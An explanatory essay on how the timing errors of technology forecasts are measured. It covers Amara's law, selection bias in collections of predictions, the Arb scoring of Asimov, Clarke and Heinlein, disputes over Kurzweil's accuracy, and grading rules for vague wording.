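# Are the most confident technology forecasters too early? How timing errors in forecasts are assessed

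## What it means for a forecast to be early and a forecaster to be confident

A technology forecast usually gives a year by which something will exist or be widely used. The forecaster can be wrong about the thing, the year, or both. People who take speculative technologies seriously have a reputation for being wrong mostly about the year, predicting things that do arrive, but later than they expected. So when an enthusiast expects some machine by 2035, listeners add a decade. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had encountered the same reasoning about artificial intelligence, that people repeatedly over-hyped the field in the past, so today's projections are probably over-optimistic too. Judging whether this adjustment is justified requires checking the record of past forecasts, which requires fixed definitions of "early" and "confident".

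### Amara's law

The best-known form of the claim is Amara's law, the idea that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little of it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates Amara's wording to 1978 and quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who had already called the idea a "modern maxim" in 1965. Licklider defined the short run as one year and the long run as five or ten. Bill Gates's version, which the quotations site WIST (2023) traces to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, uses two years and ten years. According to *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara, told the journalist Matt Ridley that Amara probably first put the idea into words in the 1960s or 1970s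 and considered it an observation more than a law.

In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein argues that people err in both directions because they look at the technology and ignore the economy it has to enter. Designers overlook procurement rules, compatibility checks, training and the routines of the people who are supposed to switch, so adoption takes longer than they expect. They also overlook what happens once thousands of firms have worked through those frictions and built on each other's results. In one of his cases, digital music, MP3 compression already worked well while Napster was fighting over copyright, but it took roughly two more decades of licensing deals, payment systems and phones to produce the streaming business. Saffo (2008), in *Embracing Uncertainty*, warns, "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance." He attributes the errors to people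 expecting straight-line growth from technologies that grow along S-curves.

Amara's law is about the size of effects, though, and a forecast's timing error is about dates. Saffo's picture makes it possible to get from one to the other. Suppose a forecaster expects adoption of some product to rise by 4 percentage points a year, while actual adoption after t years follows the S-curve

A(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.4(t − 14))).

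The line and the curve meet at about year 15, which is also when Ridley guesses that expectations of a new technology are about right. The forecaster expects 20% adoption in year 5, but it comes in year 10.5, so the forecast is five and a half years early. The same forecaster expects 80% adoption in year 20, but it comes in year 17.5, so that forecast is two and a half years late. On this reading, the law predicts that forecasts of a technology's first modest effects will be early and forecasts of its large effects will be late, so it doesn't justify adding a decade to every forecast.

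Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, is hard to refute as it stands. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review, the roboticist Rodney Brooks illustrates the law with GPS, whose first satellites were launched in 1978. The programme was nearly cancelled several times in the 1980s, had its first operational use in the 1991 Gulf War, and now helps to synchronise the American electrical grid. Brooks then applies the law to AI and asks how long the long term is. Unless someone specifies a number of years, every disappointment can be assigned to the short run and every success to the long run, so no observation counts against the law.

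### Muehlhauser's impression

In a post called *Futurism’s Track Record*, Muehlhauser described his impressions from tracking down many old technology predictions and reading histories of invention. He thought that educated opinion at any given time greatly underestimates what will become technically feasible. Futurists seemed to him to judge feasibility far better, provided they respect known physics, but they were often too optimistic about timelines. He thought they were no better than anyone else at foreseeing long-term social consequences, or at telling which working prototypes would make commercial sense.

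Muehlhauser called these impressions. A systematic survey would have been expensive, and he asked whether anyone wanted to write a doctoral thesis on the subject. One reader replied with a more pessimistic summary, drawn from Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, that most predictions are wrong whoever makes them and that too much optimism is more common than too much caution. That reader agrees with Muehlhauser about the direction of the error but disagrees about feasibility, the part of the claim that is favorable to futurists. Muehlhauser compares futurists with everybody else and does not rank them by confidence, so the claim that the most confident forecasters are the earliest needs separate evidence.

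### Senses of "early"

"Early" means different things when it describes a forecast, an event or a person. A forecast is early when the date it gives comes before the event. If someone forecasts 2000 and the event happens in 2012, the signed timing error, which is the year of the event minus the year forecast, is plus 12.

If an event comes sooner than people expected, the event is early but the forecast was late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives an example from Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low. Someone who says AI "came early" on that test means that forecasters expected progress too late, whereas futurists are known for expecting it too soon.

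A person is early if they recognise a technology's importance before others do. Muehlhauser names Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I.J. Good as among the very few intellectuals who thought artificial general intelligence feasible in 1955. Calling someone early in this sense is a compliment, and the person may have given no date. Luu, who graded a number of well-known futurists, found that Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other early Microsoft leaders had been uncannily accurate about which technologies would matter, but their time frames were too vague to score. Their foresight may be excellent evidence of their judgement, but its timing error cannot be measured. From here on, "early forecast" means only a forecast whose date came too soon.

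### Two kinds of confidence

"Confident" has a similar problem. One can be confident that a technology will come at all, and one can be confident about the year. In symbols, a forecaster's probability that the event happens by year t is

P(t) = p × G(t),

where p is the probability that it ever happens and G(t) is the probability that it happens by year t, given that it happens at some point. Confidence in arrival is a high p. Confidence in the date is a narrow G.

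Suppose a forecaster, Hanna, is writing in 2026. She gives a 97% chance that fusion plants will one day sell electricity to a public grid. Her median estimate for when this will happen is 2060, with an 80% range from 2038 to 2120. She gives a planned hotel on the Moon a 30% chance of ever opening, but she is fairly sure that if it does, it will open between 2034 and 2037, because the investors' money runs out after that. Her confidence that something will happen is separate from her confidence about when, so a single measure of how confident she is would not be useful.

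The two kinds of confidence also interact in a way that can mislead a grader, because forecasters often report the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Hanna's colleague Tomas agrees with her about when fusion will arrive if it ever does, but he gives it only a 60% chance of ever arriving, while she gives it 97%. Her overall probability reaches 50% when G(t) is 0.5/0.97, or about 0.52, and his does when G(t) is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If the waiting time from 2026 has a lognormal distribution that fits Hanna's range, her 50% year is about 2061 and his is about 2099. If fusion then arrives in 2080, her forecast will have been 19 years early and his 19 years late, although they agreed about timing. This arithmetic could account for part of any link between confidence in arrival and earliness.

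A forecaster who is confident about the date gives a narrow range, which can be too early or too late. This confidence can be measured by asking for a range. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) had readers make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for quantities such as the number of theorems solved he asked for a 90% interval instead of a single figure. The width of the interval shows how confident the forecaster is years before anyone can grade the answer. A few older exercises asked separately whether a development would happen and when. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, went back to a 1987 Delphi study (a structured poll of experts) in which fifty licensed professionals had judged both the likelihood and the probable time course of 31 developments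 in their field. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most long-range exercises record no degree of confidence, or only words like "possibly" and "likely", which different people use for very different probabilities.

### Five outcomes of a dated forecast

A forecast with a date can end in one of five ways. The table shows them for a hypothetical forecast that an event will happen in 2010. A grader checks the forecast at the end of 2025 and counts it as on time if the event happened no more than five years before or after 2010.

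| Outcome | What the grader finds | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Never happens | The event has become impossible | None |
| Not yet | No event by the end of 2025, but it could still come | At least +16 years, if it comes |
| Early but correct | The event happened in 2019 | +9 years |
| On time | The event happened in 2012 | +2 years |
| Late | The event happened in 2001 | −9 years |

Only the last three rows have a computable error. The "not yet" grade is temporary, because every forecast in that row will turn out to be either early but correct or never fulfilled. The claim about futurists is in effect a prediction that many of these forecasts will turn out to be early but correct. A critic who classifies every overdue forecast as "never happens" assumes that none of them will.

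Published reviews do not always distinguish the five. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) graded 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* as very likely before the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that eight experts marked each item "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?" There is a grade for overdue forecasts but none for early but correct ones, which is reasonable so soon after the deadline. Anything the panel marked "Not Yet" may have happened since, and would then need a different grade.

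The wording of the date also matters. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Carie Mullins, 2018), a review commissioned by Open Philanthropy, treated every forecast as a statement that an event would first occur in about a given year. Open Philanthropy noted that this makes "approximately correct" measurable but also leads to some counterintuitive verdicts. For example, Kahn and Wiener expected their innovations before 2000, "usually long before". An invention made in 1985 would fulfil that forecast, but a grader who reads it as "in about 2000" would call the forecast 15 years too late.

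### A version of the claim that can fail

Given these distinctions, the testable claim is that among forecasts with similar horizons, the more confident ones have a larger positive signed timing error. The horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it gives. The claim is false if confident and hesitant forecasters are equally early, even if all of them are early by twenty years, which would seem to support Amara's law. It is also false if the confident forecasters only make larger errors in both directions. The claim needs separate tests for confidence that the technology will arrive and confidence in the date, since it may hold for one and not the other.

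Matching forecasts by horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted date, matters because timing errors are lopsided. A forecast of a future event can be early by any amount, but it cannot be late by more than its horizon. Somebody who in 2000 predicted an event for 2005 could be at most five years late but might be fifty years early. If confident people tend to make short-range forecasts, they will look earlier than others for that reason alone. But when two people make forecasts of the same event in the same year, the one who names the sooner date is earlier by definition, and requiring equal horizons would remove the difference being studied. Such pairs call for a direct comparison, while matching is suited to forecasts of different events.

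Calibration is different from earliness, though people often confuse them. A forecaster is well calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely occur. A success rate therefore means little without the stated probabilities. As Muehlhauser points out, a forecaster who is right half the time did well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scores the mismatch between probability and frequency on a scale where zero is perfect, 0.01 means an average gap of about 10 percentage points, and 0.04 means a gap of about 20. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a date given with 50% confidence should prove too early about as often as too late. Likewise, nine in ten 90% ranges should contain the true year. A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow but miss equally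 often on both sides is overconfident without being early.

Kahn and Wiener show how far calibration can take a grader. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, and supports the reading from a second list in the same book. There they gave 25 "less likely" possibilities at even money, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. The main hundred must then stand above 83%. Albright's panel judged about 45% of them accurate. On Tetlock's scale a gap that size would score roughly 0.23. Even on a softer reading that Muehlhauser considers, with each innovation at 65 to 90%, the two were overconfident.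 Were they early? The success rate cannot settle it, because the failures may include inventions that came in 2010, inventions still to come and inventions that never will. For that a grader needs dates, and has to work in roughly this order:

1. Choose the forecasts by a rule that takes no account of how they turned out.
2. Write down what would count as the event, then establish whether it happened and in what year.
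3. Compute the signed and absolute timing errors of the forecasts whose events have happened.
4. Decide how to count the forecasts whose events have not happened, since the earliest forecasts of all may be among them.
5. Compare the errors with those in earlier reviews, to see how early forecasters are in general.
6. Sort the forecasts by confidence in arrival and, separately, by confidence in the date, and see whether the errors grow with either.

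## Choosing which forecasts to grade

The choice of which forecasts to grade can determine whether forecasters look too early or too late, even if every quotation is accurate. They look too early if the sample consists of predictions of flying cars and Moon bases, and too late if it consists of scientists' dismissals of the aeroplane.

A collection of predictions can lean toward early dates even if nobody cherry-picks. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the research group AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the twenty-first century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, because it would be part of the world they are describing, so someone collecting predictions from the books would miss the later dates.

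Suppose the books came out in 2000 and each author meant the middle of a decade, so the ten forecast dates are 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095, with an average of 2050. The collector finds only the five dates from 2005 to 2045, which average 2025. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the ten forecasts were on average 20 years too late, but the five in the collection were on average five years too early. More careful grading would not correct this, because the collector has computed all five errors correctly.

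### How short forecasts get into the record

AI Impacts describes several other causes of the same bias. People tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, and books and articles are supposed to be surprising, so a forecaster with an unusual date is more likely to publish it. This favours very distant dates as well as very near ones. But nearer events are more worrying, so someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print what they write. Optimists about a technology are also more likely to join the field and become its experts.

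People who compile forecasts also introduce bias when they record only one side of a disagreement, and anyone who reuses their collections takes on that bias. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. A dataset of AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil and recorded nothing for Kapor. The same dataset had several forecasts of "70 years" from a group who had apparently had to choose between AI within 70 years, AI much later, and never. It included only the people who chose the first answer. If the question had asked about 40 years, the dataset would have contained forecasts of 40 years instead. AI Impacts says that it has since corrected at least part of this problem.

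AI Impacts estimated the combined size of these biases by comparing public statements with surveys. Answering a survey takes little effort, and most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions, so a respondent doesn't need a startling opinion to be counted. The median survey forecast of human-level AI was less than a decade later than the median public statement, "at a very rough estimate". This difference gives the combined size of the biases only if surveys and statements have no other reason to differ, and AI Impacts knew of none.

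Surveys have their own selection problem, because their medians depend partly on which groups are keenest to answer. Between 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Replies came from 65% of the people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 29% of a list of the hundred most-cited living AI authors, and 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The median answer was 2040 among the conference-goers and 2050 in both the most-cited group and the Greek association. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the median for the whole survey was also 2040.

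How much publication bias matters depends on whose forecasts are being graded. If the claim is that futurists who publish dates are too early, then published dates are the right sample, even with that bias. But a grader can't assume that survey forecasts have the same error, because survey respondents include people who would never have written a book about the subject.

### The dispute over famous failures

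Selection can also make forecasters look too late. In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord warns readers not to rely on eminent scientists who call a technology impossible or distant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a related argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Both use the same three cases:

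- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". By Ord's account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". He was running the first one by the end of 1942.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903.

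Only Wright's forecast has a date, 1951, which gives a signed timing error of −48 years. Rutherford and Fermi doubted that the technology would arrive at all, so their forecasts can be assessed for confidence but not for timing error. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi also said, in about 1940, that net power from fission was fifty years off if it was possible, but Yudkowsky says he didn't keep the citation.

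Yudkowsky argues that an expert who can't see how to build something feels much the same whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty, so the expert's forecast of "fifty years" carries little information. He doesn't claim that experts' forecasts are usually too late, and he grants that people once correctly said powered flight was decades away. Testing his argument requires grading the correct forecasts of "fifty years" as well as the wrong ones, but lists of famous failures omit the correct ones.

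*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, largely agrees with both men's conclusions but re-examines the cases, often using Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had called impossible, so the forecast helped cause its own failure. There is some debate over exactly when Szilard had his idea and how much of the problem he had solved. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. When asked what he meant by "remote possibility", Fermi said ten per cent. He may have been well calibrated, but nobody can tell without seeing his other forecasts. The evidence for Wright's 1901 remark is a speech he gave in 1908, and he may have embellished or misremembered the story. He may also have been venting his frustration without meaning the remark as a forecast. In any case, he said it in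 private, so it is weak evidence about experts' public forecasts.

Commenters on the post were not persuaded. One noted that every fact the critic had checked was accurate, and argued that the link between Rutherford and Szilard strengthens Ord's case, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. The critic partly conceded this. Another commenter replied that "remote possibility" misleads a listener whether the expert misjudged the odds or only described them badly. Even at 10%, Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible a few years before he produced one, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed. A third doubted that these cases were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. An ingenious critic can find a reason not to count almost any bad forecast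 as a serious one.

The commenters are mostly right about the individual cases, but the critic has a second objection that holds even if every case is perfect. Ord and Yudkowsky probably found these examples by looking for failures, or remembered them because they were failures. The critic argues that such a search would succeed almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. To use invented numbers, suppose history contains 1,000 expert forecasts about technology and someone searches all of them for four bad failures. If each forecast has a 1% chance of failing, there will be about ten failures, and the chance of finding at least four is about 99%. If each has a 99% chance of failing, finding four is practically certain, so the four failures are very weak evidence for either rate over the other. Four failures in four forecasts drawn at random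 would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that is about 96% if experts nearly always fail and one in a hundred million if they nearly always succeed.

One commenter used hand-picked cases to set a minimum on how often major advances come as a surprise. If there have been only about a hundred technological advances of the first importance, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of such advances surprised almost the whole world, however the examples were chosen. This minimum is roughly what Ord needs, because he advises only against staking lives on an expert's dismissal. It doesn't set a maximum or show whether experts are more often too late than too early. Anyone grading the timing of forecasts needs to know which error is more common, and therefore needs the forgotten forecasts too.

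### Scoring three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review meant to avoid this problem. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. In response, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, and wanted an answer that didn't rest on people famous for having been right. Karnofsky therefore picked writers famous for something else, as he explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He vaguely remembered that people talk about the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He briefly checked whether their predictions seemed relevant before going ahead, but he says he hadn't tried the same exercise on anyone else and discarded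 the results.

The firm Arb Research did the work in about eight weeks. It gathered 475 digital files, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction, and used text searches and manual reading to extract every prediction it could find. It excluded their fiction and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. Contractors helped mark each prediction as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous, with near misses counted as ambiguous. Scorers also rated difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a prescient forecast with no trend behind it. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of a correction. The table gives the results for forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5, and both hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases.

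| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficult forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke's hit rate was similar, but many of his correct forecasts amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting. Karnofsky thought Heinlein did badly, since many of his hits were obvious, such as the absence of time travel. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

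The design answers much of the selection objection. Karnofsky chose the writers without knowing their scores, and Arb included their failures as well as their successes. Arb also kept forecasts that something would not happen, such as Asimov's correct forecast that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars by 2014. AI Impacts found that the AI dataset lacked such forecasts. Some selection bias probably remains. A science fiction writer whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to become one of the Big Three. Arb could get only a third of their nonfiction in digital form, and that third may not be typical of the rest. Clarke also supplied 325 of the 458 forecasts, so any pooled figure mostly reflects his record.

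The results provide little evidence about timing, however. Most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally gave these the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. This is reasonable for deciding whether a forecast is old enough to grade, but a timing error computed from such a date would measure Arb's assumption. Only 25 of the 458 were difficult forecasts about technology itself with a definite date, and 11 of these were correct, 7 incorrect and 7 ambiguous. Karnofsky also didn't ask Arb to record how confident the writers were, so we can't tell from the data whether the more confident predictions were earlier.

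Karnofsky considers it in many ways "unfair" to judge today's AI forecasts by this record. The three writers gave no probabilities and little or no reasoning, and he saw no sign that they had collected evidence or weighed opposing arguments. Forecasts of transformative AI draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours, and the forecasters have generally trained themselves in calibration. He guesses that this work makes the AI forecasts better, but says there is plenty of room for debate about how much. His review can't settle that because all three writers were making casual predictions, so it has no careful group for comparison. He adds that even if AI forecasts were only as good as Asimov's, or as bad as Heinlein's, they would still justify taking his thesis about the century seriously. That argument depends on what is at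 stake, and it would hold even if every date were decades too early.

### Rules for drawing the sample

Before reading any forecasts, a grader should fix the list of sources and write down what will not count as a forecast, such as jokes, fiction, or remarks reported years later. The list can be every article in a journal between two dates, or all the nonfiction of named authors, as long as a stranger could reproduce it from the description. Fame for being right or wrong is a bad criterion. Wright's 1901 remark might well be excluded under such rules, but a rule made after the grader has seen that he was 48 years off is one of the convenient excuses that the LessWrong commenter complained about.

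The grader then takes every dated forecast from these sources, including the dull ones and those that give a date before which something will not happen, as Carie Mullins's 2018 review did for the documents it covered. Two careful readers will still produce different lists. Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could extract the predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14. OpenAI's o1 model recovered ten of them. Spicer suspects that it skipped two about fertility because it didn't classify them as technological, and that it merged a space station and a return to the Moon with other predictions about space. GPT-4o, an earlier model, found between 6 and 17 predictions in repeated runs on the same text. Counting a space station and a Moon landing as one forecast or two affects every percentage that follows, so the grader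 needs a rule for splitting statements, and ideally a second reader who applies it independently.

A sample of forecasts should also include people who answer "never". At a conference on AI held at Dartmouth College in 2006, the organisers asked when machines would, at the earliest, be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". Keeping only the answers with an upper limit would leave 23 people, all of whom expected it by 2056. Müller and Bostrom, who report this poll, gave their own respondents a "never" box but left those answers out of their averages. Only 7 of the 170 respondents ticked it when asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, so the omission hardly matters there, but 28 ticked it for a 90% chance. If those 28 count as later than any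 year, the median of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way up the 142 dated answers instead of halfway, so the published median of 2075 is probably somewhat too early.

If an event happens after someone forecast that it never would, the forecast was too late, but the size of its error can't be measured. It can be included in a count of early and late forecasts, but not in an average error. A forecast that an event won't happen before a certain year gives a minimum error. For example, Mitch Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2027 under the terms of the bet, his forecast will have been at least two years too late.

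Finally, the grader should report what they dropped and at which stage: sources that nobody could find, people who didn't reply, forecasts without dates, and forecasts too vague to judge. Readers can then see how much the result depends on those decisions. Asimov's hit rate of 44%, for example, falls to 35% if his 14 ambiguous forecasts and near misses count as failures, and rises to 56% if they count as successes.

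## Deciding whether and when a forecast came true

After choosing the forecasts, a grader has to decide whether each event happened and in which year. Two graders who agree on every historical fact can still give the same forecaster very different scores, because most technologies have several plausible arrival dates and most forecasts can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Demonstration, product and common use

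Suppose someone predicted in 1980 that cars would drive themselves by 2000. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. He thinks people first saw the idea as practical in 2007, when driverless vehicles competed in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he notes that by the end of 2024 Waymo had a taxi service in San Francisco with no driver in the car. By August 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in the city, a tiny fraction of the cars there.

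| What counts as arrival | Year | Signed timing error of the forecast for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives itself on a freeway in a demonstration | 1987 | −13 years |
| Driverless vehicles compete in the Urban Challenge | 2007 | +7 years |
| Passengers can hail a driverless taxi in San Francisco | 2024 | +24 years |
| Self-driving cars are in common use | 2027 at the earliest | At least +27 years |

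The forecast is either 13 years late or at least 27 years early, depending only on the criterion. A demonstration comes before a product, and a product comes before common use, so a stricter criterion can only shift the timing error toward early. Someone who wants futurists to look too early can therefore require common use, while a defender can accept a demonstration. Brooks estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, that hardware takes longer, and that the technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. These figures are rough because he bases them on a few well-known cases, but even a ten-year gap between when two criteria are met can turn a late forecast into an early one.

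In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They counted a technology as available if somebody in any technologically developed country had built a system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. They argue against using adoption as the criterion because armies often don't field a new weapon until they need it, so a count of deployed weapons would partly measure politics. They also found readiness easier to judge than impact or adoption. Their argument is strong for weapons but weaker for forecasts about how people will live, because a tested prototype can exist without changing daily life.

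Even with this criterion, the score depended on the counting method. The average rating was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). If every forecast that was at least half true counts as a success, the success rate is 81%. It rises to 89% if a forecast only has to describe a direction of research that has advanced and still attracts investment. That test is too lenient for grading dates, because a forecast can pass it even if the system it predicted doesn't exist yet.

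Sometimes whether a forecast came true depends on its exact wording. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars will "exist" by 2010 as fulfilled, since someone had developed them by then, but not a forecast that they will be "commonplace". The meaning of a term can also change after the forecast is made. In 2018 Brooks predicted that Americans with enough money would not be able to buy a flying car before 2036, by which he meant a vehicle that could also drive on roads. People now use the term for electric multi-rotor helicopters without wheels. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, says the head of one company told him it had sold six single-seaters at $4 million each. By the new meaning, his prediction has arguably failed already. But a forecaster can't know what a term will mean later, so the grader should use the meaning it had when the forecast was written.

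If the forecaster doesn't name a stage, the grader should choose one for the whole sample before looking up any dates, and also report the errors for a second stage. The grader should handle forecasts of "general AI" the same way, choosing among the term's many competing definitions.

### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have been accurate, and his supporters repeat the figure. One of them, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, says that of 147 predictions since the 1990s, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited, as it stood when his article came out, and found an accuracy of 7%.

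The allowance for near misses explains little of the difference. Without those 12 predictions, Kurzweil's score falls from 86% to 78%, which removes 8 points of a 79-point gap. The rest must come from which statements each side counted and how generously it read them. The 147 predictions and the Wikipedia list may not contain the same items. If they did, Luu would have judged about 10 predictions correct and Diamandis 127, so they would disagree about at least 117. They could hardly disagree that often over plain facts, such as whether a product was on sale in a given year, so most of the disagreement would have to be about what the predictions meant.

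Luu complains that Kurzweil rounds up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. A lenient grader might count the prediction as correct because life expectancy kept rising, while a strict one would count it as wrong because the annual gain came nowhere near a full year.

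Graders also need a rule for revised dates. Luu reads Kurzweil's 2001 prediction as meaning unlimited life expectancy by 2011. By 2016 Kurzweil was giving 2029, so in 15 years the predicted date had moved 18 years later. The grader should keep the original forecast and record the revision as a separate one, because otherwise a forecaster could keep changing the date and the forecast would never be overdue.

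Luu's figure is more credible than Kurzweil's because Luu has less at stake and published his grading so readers can check it. But both figures are success rates, so neither measures timing error.

### Two gradings of *The Year 2000*

Graders of Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* seem to agree much better. Mullins scored 12 of 32 forecasts from the book as successes, or 37.5%, close to the 45% from Albright's panel. In 2016, Muehlhauser decided against grading the forecasts a third time because he thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that repeating the work would add little.

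The two results are not closely comparable. Albright's panel asked whether each innovation had materialised by the time of grading. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 1967 about 2000 counted as correct if the event happened between roughly 1990 and 2010. An invention that arrived in 2006 would therefore count as a success only under Mullins's rule, and one that arrived before 1990 only under Albright's. Albright graded only the list of innovations, while Mullins also included forecasts about population and the labour force. Mullins's figure also comes from only 32 forecasts, so chance alone could move it by about 15 points.

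At least three of the twenty forecasts that Mullins counted as failures predicted events 31 to 35 years later than they happened, so not all twenty are evidence of excessive optimism. Her team found that what one of the book's population forecasts predicted for 2000 had happened in 1965, two years before the book came out. It dated the outcomes of two labour-force forecasts to 1968 and 1969.

Albright's scoring mixed whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. Each of the eight experts marked a forecast from 1 ("Bingo", for truly remarkable predictions) to 5 ("What?"), with 2 for "Okay" and 3 for "Not Yet". The forecast counted as accurate if the marks averaged 2 or lower. A forecast with seven "Okay" marks and one "Not Yet" would average 2.125 and fail. One with four "Bingo" marks and four "Not Yet" marks would average exactly 2 and pass, although half the panel thought it hadn't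 happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranks like these is technically wrong, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

The experts also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. A grader can't make an old forecast less vague, but can treat vague wording the same way every time.

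### Limiting the grader's discretion

Mullins's team worked from a written lexicon, a list of fixed readings for vague words. These are some of the entries.

| Words in the forecast | Mullins's reading |
|---|---|
| "Soon", "near future" | 1 to 5 years |
| "Not too distant future" | 6 to 10 years |
| "Several" | 4 to 10 |
| "Significant" growth | More than 15% |
| "Substantial" growth | More than 30% |
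| "Will", "should", "likely", "probably" | The event will happen |
| "May", "could", "perhaps" | Not a forecast, so left out |
| "In the 21st century" | Impossible to grade |

A lexicon keeps graders from reading "soon" as three years for a forecaster they like and one year for a forecaster they don't. But it can also introduce bias. Mullins dates a forecast "by 1990" to 1990, but treats "within 20 years", written in 1970, as a range from 1970 to 1990 and measures the error from the midpoint, 1980. If the event happens in 1989, the first forecast is one year late and the second is nine years early, although both set the same deadline. Dating both forecasts to the deadline would avoid this.

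Fixed readings also discard information about confidence. If graders read both "likely" and "will" as meaning that the event will happen, they can't test whether more confident forecasters are earlier. Kott and Perconti lost the same information when they turned statements like "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" into plain assertions. Graders who want to study confidence should keep the original wording beside the simplified version.

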